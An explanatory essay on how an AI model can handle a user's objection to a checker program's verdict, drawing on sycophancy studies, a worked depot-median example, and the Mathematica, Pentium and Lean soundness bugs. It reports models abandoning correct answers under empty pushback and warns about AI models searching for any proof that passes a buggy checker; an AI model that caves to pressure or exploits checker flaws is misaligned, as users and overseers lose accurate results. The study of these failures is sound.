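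However, an assistant that has wrongly rejected a correct result should change its answer when the user objects. A study that only counts changed answers would record this as a fault. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the usual measure for treating correcting an error the same as giving in to the user.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted them separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply before answering again. The table shows the results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for short replies (at most 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words) and long ones (at most 1,024 tokens).

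| Model and reply length | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, short** | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| **Qwen3-4B, long** | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B, short** | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B, long** | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With room to reason, the models repaired far more of their mistakes and abandoned about as many right answers as before, or somewhat more. Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be that share, k the share of right answers that it abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

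$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 76%, and the model started at 66%. If its first answers had been right 90% of the time and the other two rates had stayed the same, the same challenge would have made it less accurate.

These rates also show that an assistant's "You're right, I apologise" is only weak evidence that the user is right. Qwen3-4B was about 3.2 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If its original verdict had an even chance of being right, a reversal would still leave a 24% chance that the original was right.

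*Not One Belief* (2026) is less encouraging. It studied conversational question answering, including short factual answers, and found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. A model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned, but it may be able to rework a problem when challenged, and checking a program is more like reworking a problem.

Making the model less willing to change its answers isn't a good solution, because it then corrects fewer of its wrong ones. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity until it no longer abandoned any right answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In this test the model answered without reasoning first. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least with short replies. All four models are much smaller than the assistants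 most people use. None of them had run any code, and an assistant that can point to a program's output may give in less often.

### Defending the code

By the time the user objects, the faulty checker is part of the assistant's own earlier work, and models can be worse at finding mistakes there. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The *blind spot* is

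$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the error is in the model's own answer}}{\text{success rate when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Some of the errors should have been easy for any model, such as a trivial sum that was off by one. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed.

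When a user disputes a checker's verdict, a model with this blind spot would probably search the user's claim for mistakes more carefully than its own program. That is the wrong priority when the model has only just written the program.

The effect may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. Tsui found that models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot, and many current assistants work this way. Planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that the models could have caught.

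*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a fresh session, where the model sees the work as outside input. The paper assumes that this removes the blind spot but doesn't measure the effect directly. A user could do this by pasting the claim and the program into a new conversation and asking whether the program tests the claim. It's better to leave out who wrote the program and what it returned, since either could influence the answer.

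### Six steps

An assistant that takes an objection seriously can work through the following steps, stopping to repair the checker whenever it finds a bug:

1. **Restate the claim and ask the user to confirm it.** Every later step compares something with the claim, so a misreading here would spoil all of them.
2. **Compute the witness by hand.** This settles who is right about that one case without relying on any code.
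3. **Shrink the witness to the smallest case that still fails.** A small case has fewer intermediate values, and the user can follow all of them.
4. **Print the intermediate values and find the first one that differs from the user's.** The later ones may be wrong only because that one is.
5. **Repeat the test in exact arithmetic.** This removes rounding errors but leaves every other bug in place, so it is most useful after the other repairs.
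6. **Write a second checker that uses another method.** This takes the most work, and a disagreement between two programs doesn't by itself show which one is wrong or where.

The order isn't sacred. If the witness is too large to compute by hand, the assistant should shrink it before trying.

### A dispute about a depot

Suppose a user claims that if several shops stand along a straight road, a depot at the median shop has the smallest possible total distance to all of them. The assistant tests this on random lists of seven shops, with positions in whole kilometres:

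```python
import random
for trial in range(1000):
    shops = [random.randint(0, 40) for _ in range(7)]
    median = shops[len(shops) // 2]
    here = sum(abs(s - median) for s in shops)
    best = min(sum(abs(s - p) for s in shops) for p in shops)
    assert here <= best, f"FAIL for {shops}: {here} at the median, {best} elsewhere"
```

The program prints "FAIL for [12, 5, 31, 8, 27, 3, 19]: 65 at the median, 61 elsewhere", and the assistant says that the claim is false. The user objects that the claim held in every case they tried. The assistant could give in and say that the claim must be true, but it would have no better reason for saying so than before. It could also insist that a depot at kilometre 12 has a total distance of 61, which is correct but doesn't refute the claim.

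The assistant restates the user's claim: "The median shop is the middle one in order along the road. If the number of shops is even, either of the middle two qualifies. You claim that no other place on the road has a smaller total distance." The user confirms this and adds that the real positions are in tenths of a kilometre.

The assistant checks the counterexample by hand. In order, the shops are at 3, 5, 8, 12, 19, 27 and 31, so the median is 12. The distances from 12 are 9, 7, 4, 0, 7, 15 and 19, which add up to 61. The program reported 65 at the median, so it is wrong about this case. The assistant can already withdraw its refutation, though it doesn't yet know whether the claim is true.

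The assistant shrinks the failing input by removing shops and lowering the numbers as long as the program still returns FAIL. Testing libraries such as Hypothesis do this automatically. The assistant ends up with three shops at 0, 1 and 0, where the program reports 2 at the median and 1 elsewhere. It can't shrink the input to two shops because both positions would then have the same total.

The bug shows up in the first intermediate value the program calculates, the median. The program gets 1, but the user gets 0, because the shops in order are at 0, 0 and 1. The program took the middle item of the list without sorting it first. Replacing `shops` with `sorted(shops)` on that line fixes the bug.

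**Exact arithmetic.** The repaired program passes a thousand lists of whole numbers. The assistant then varies the number of shops and uses tenths of a kilometre, as the user does. For shops at 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, the program prints FAIL again, with 0.8 at the median and 0.7999999999999999 elsewhere. By hand, both totals are 0.8. If the assistant measures in units of 100 metres, the positions are 0, 0, 1 and 7, both totals are 8, and the test passes. The original program avoided this rounding error because it used only whole numbers.

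Another method is to count the shops on each side of the depot. Moving the depot slightly to the right brings it closer to every shop on its right and takes it just as far away from every other shop, so the total distance falls as long as more than half of the shops are on the right. The same is true in the other direction, so the total is smallest where neither side has more than half of the shops, which is at the median. A checker that counts shops needs no sorting and no sums that rounding could spoil. It also covers depots between two shops, which the original checker never tested. In this case the argument is also a proof, so it settles the dispute.

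### Why a second program may repeat the mistake

If the assistant misread the claim when it wrote the first checker, it may well misread it again when it writes a second. A second checker is easy to write, and two programs that agree look convincing even when both rest on the same misreading.

Engineers long hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities independently write a missile-defence program from the same description. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

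*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed an initial screening of 200 cases. Of these, 27 made no mistakes in the million test cases. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

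Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If a user claimed that these points fit inside a circle of radius 6, a checker with this mistake would reject the claim, and so would a second checker with the same mistake.

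Changing the programming language didn't reliably help. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different company's agent didn't always help either.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent programs would have achieved. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent programs.

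Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially among more accurate models. If that continues, the most accurate model available for a second opinion may also be one of the least independent.

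The effect on confidence can be large. In the earlier example, a second independent FAIL lowered confidence in a claim from 62% to 23%. Suppose instead that when one checker wrongly rejects a correct claim, a second checker written by the same model has a 60% chance of rejecting it too, a figure chosen only for illustration. The second FAIL would then lower confidence only to about 50%.

A second program is still worth having. Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. In a dispute, a second checker is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because two programs that give different answers can't both be right. Checkers are more likely to disagree if they use different methods, as the two depot checkers do, and if different models write them.

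### When Mathematica was wrong

Sometimes the checker's code is correct but the software beneath it is faulty. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe such a case in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*. They were trying to extend a 1961 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Gábor Szegő, which states that certain determinants are always positive. They suspected that this was also true of a wider family, and had computers search that family for a negative determinant. They used only whole numbers, so that rounding couldn't affect the result.

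One of them used the mathematics program Mathematica and found apparent counterexamples. Another used a competing program, Maple, and found that they weren't counterexamples. They rechecked their own methods from scratch and concluded that one of the two programs had to be wrong.

Two observations suggested that Mathematica was at fault. It produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which mathematicians had already proved, and it gave different answers when it ran the same calculation twice.

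This persuaded the three authors, but they thought their problem was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they dropped the original mathematics and looked for the simplest calculation that went wrong. They filled a 14 × 14 table with random whole numbers between −99 and 99, multiplied the columns by large powers of ten, and added small random numbers. Mathematica often gave two different determinants for the same table. In the example they printed, it returned about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and a third program, Sage, both gave about 2.0 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both of Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

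The error affected versions of Mathematica that the company had sold since November 2010. The company received a report of it in October 2013 and replied that there did seem to be "a serious mistake". An exact calculation can therefore be wrong if the software that carries it out has a bug. Repeating the calculation in Mathematica would have exposed this bug only because the answers happened to vary.

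### When the processor was wrong

Durán and colleagues compare their bug to one that Thomas Nicely found in 1994 in the Pentium, then Intel's newest processor. Nicely, a mathematician at a college in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of *twin primes*, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. That June, soon after adding a Pentium computer to the machines he was using, he noticed that his results were inconsistent.

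He spent the next four months ruling out other explanations, including mistakes in his own program and faults in other parts of the computer. He traced the error to one pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. When the Pentium divided 1 by the smaller of the two, every digit after the eighth was wrong.

This gave him a test that anyone with a Pentium could repeat in seconds. If you divide 1 by a number and then multiply by the same number, you should get 1, or extremely close to it. The Pentium gave about 0.999999996, which people could see was wrong without knowing anything about twin primes. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed them, but in December it agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked.

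### A false disproof that two proof checkers accepted

The *Collatz conjecture* states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof that he had produced with the help of AI. The proof assistant Lean had a bug that let the disproof pass, and so did nanoda, a separate program that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language to check Lean's proofs. By the usual standards, acceptance by both programs was about as strong as evidence from a computer gets.

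Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote a postmortem. According to the extracts in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's *kernel*, the core that ultimately accepts or rejects every proof, failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had an unrelated bug and accepted the faulty expression there. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had a fix, about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

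On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition, and the developers had a fix within an hour. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a false one, so software that can prove "False" can prove anything, including both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. After Gopinathan's proof, nobody needed to study the number theory in Kumar's proof to know that Lean's approval didn't show it was correct.

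The release notes from Lean (2026) describe this as a bug that a "malicious" program could exploit. Someone writing proofs in the normal way would not have run into it, because other parts of Lean catch the faulty expression. The case is therefore weak evidence that Lean will accept a false refutation by accident, but it is a warning about AI models that search for any proof that passes.

De Moura's postmortem concludes that independent checkers still work, since getting past both took two different bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, offered less protection because the relevant part of its code was copied from Lean's kernel, including the bug. Checkers with no shared code can also make the same mistake. In August, Lean (2026) fixed a different bug that had let a false proof pass both Lean and nanoda. The developers believe lean4lean doesn't have that bug.

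Durán and colleagues, Nicely, and Gopinathan each replaced a difficult problem with a simpler test that anyone could see the computer had failed. The bugs they found in Mathematica, the processor and Lean became famous because they were so unusual. When an assistant's check fails, the cause is much more likely to be a program that the assistant has just written and nobody else has read than a bug in one of those systems.

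### When the checker was right

Often the inspection will show that the program was correct. Suppose the user had claimed that the best place for the depot is the average position of the shops. For shops at 0, 0 and 3, the average is 1. The total distance from there is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while the total from 0 is 3. The example meets every condition of the claim, so the claim is false, and the user can check both sums in seconds.

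The assistant should show the user this calculation instead of mentioning how many tests it ran. If the user still disagrees, the assistant can ask which number is wrong. The user will usually find a real mistake, accept the counterexample, or accept the numbers but say that the claim meant something else. In the last case, they disagree about the definition and should go back to the restated claim.

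If the user also has a proof, the assistant can check each line with the counterexample's numbers until it finds one that is false. Here it might find that the proof adds up the squares of the distances. The average is the best position for squared distances, since it gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, compared with 9 at kilometre 0. The user then has a correct theorem about squared distances, which is more useful than just hearing that the original was false.

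An objection that only repeats the claim shouldn't change the verdict. If the user simply insists after the assistant has confirmed the counterexample, the assistant should politely stand by its answer. If neither side can confirm the counterexample and no step has revealed a bug, the assistant should go back to saying that its program and the claim disagree.

### Retracting the verdict

When the checker was wrong, the assistant should start its reply by withdrawing the refutation. In the depot dispute, it could write:

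> I was wrong to say your claim is false. My program took the middle shop in the list without sorting the shops first, so it wasn't using the median. In the example I gave you, the total at the median is 61, as you said, and no other shop does better. If you changed anything because of my earlier message, I suggest changing it back. The repaired program's results match your claim in 1,000 random cases, but that isn't a proof.

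Asking the user to undo any changes matters because they may already have weakened the claim or "corrected" a formula. Explaining the bug lets them check that the assistant found a real mistake and didn't just give in. A long apology would add nothing and might make the correction harder to find.

Once the FAIL is traced to a bug in the checker, it no longer counts against the claim. The assistant's confidence in the claim should then return to what it was before the check, because finding the bug doesn't prove the claim.

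A PASS from the repaired program supports the claim, but less than usual if the assistant kept changing the program until its verdict matched the user's. The assistant can guard against this with a false control. For example, the repaired depot checker should still return FAIL if the assistant replaces the median with the average.

Lee's paper on "Are you sure?" has a good example of a plain retraction. Lee first measured the similarity between two patterns in a model's internal activity as 0.785, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. This seemed to show that one tendency caused models both to abandon right answers and to repair wrong ones. Lee then shuffled the labels at random, which should have removed any real connection, and still got values between 0.6 and 0.9. In the paper, Lee reports the original figure, explains why it was meaningless, withdraws it and uses a different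 test.
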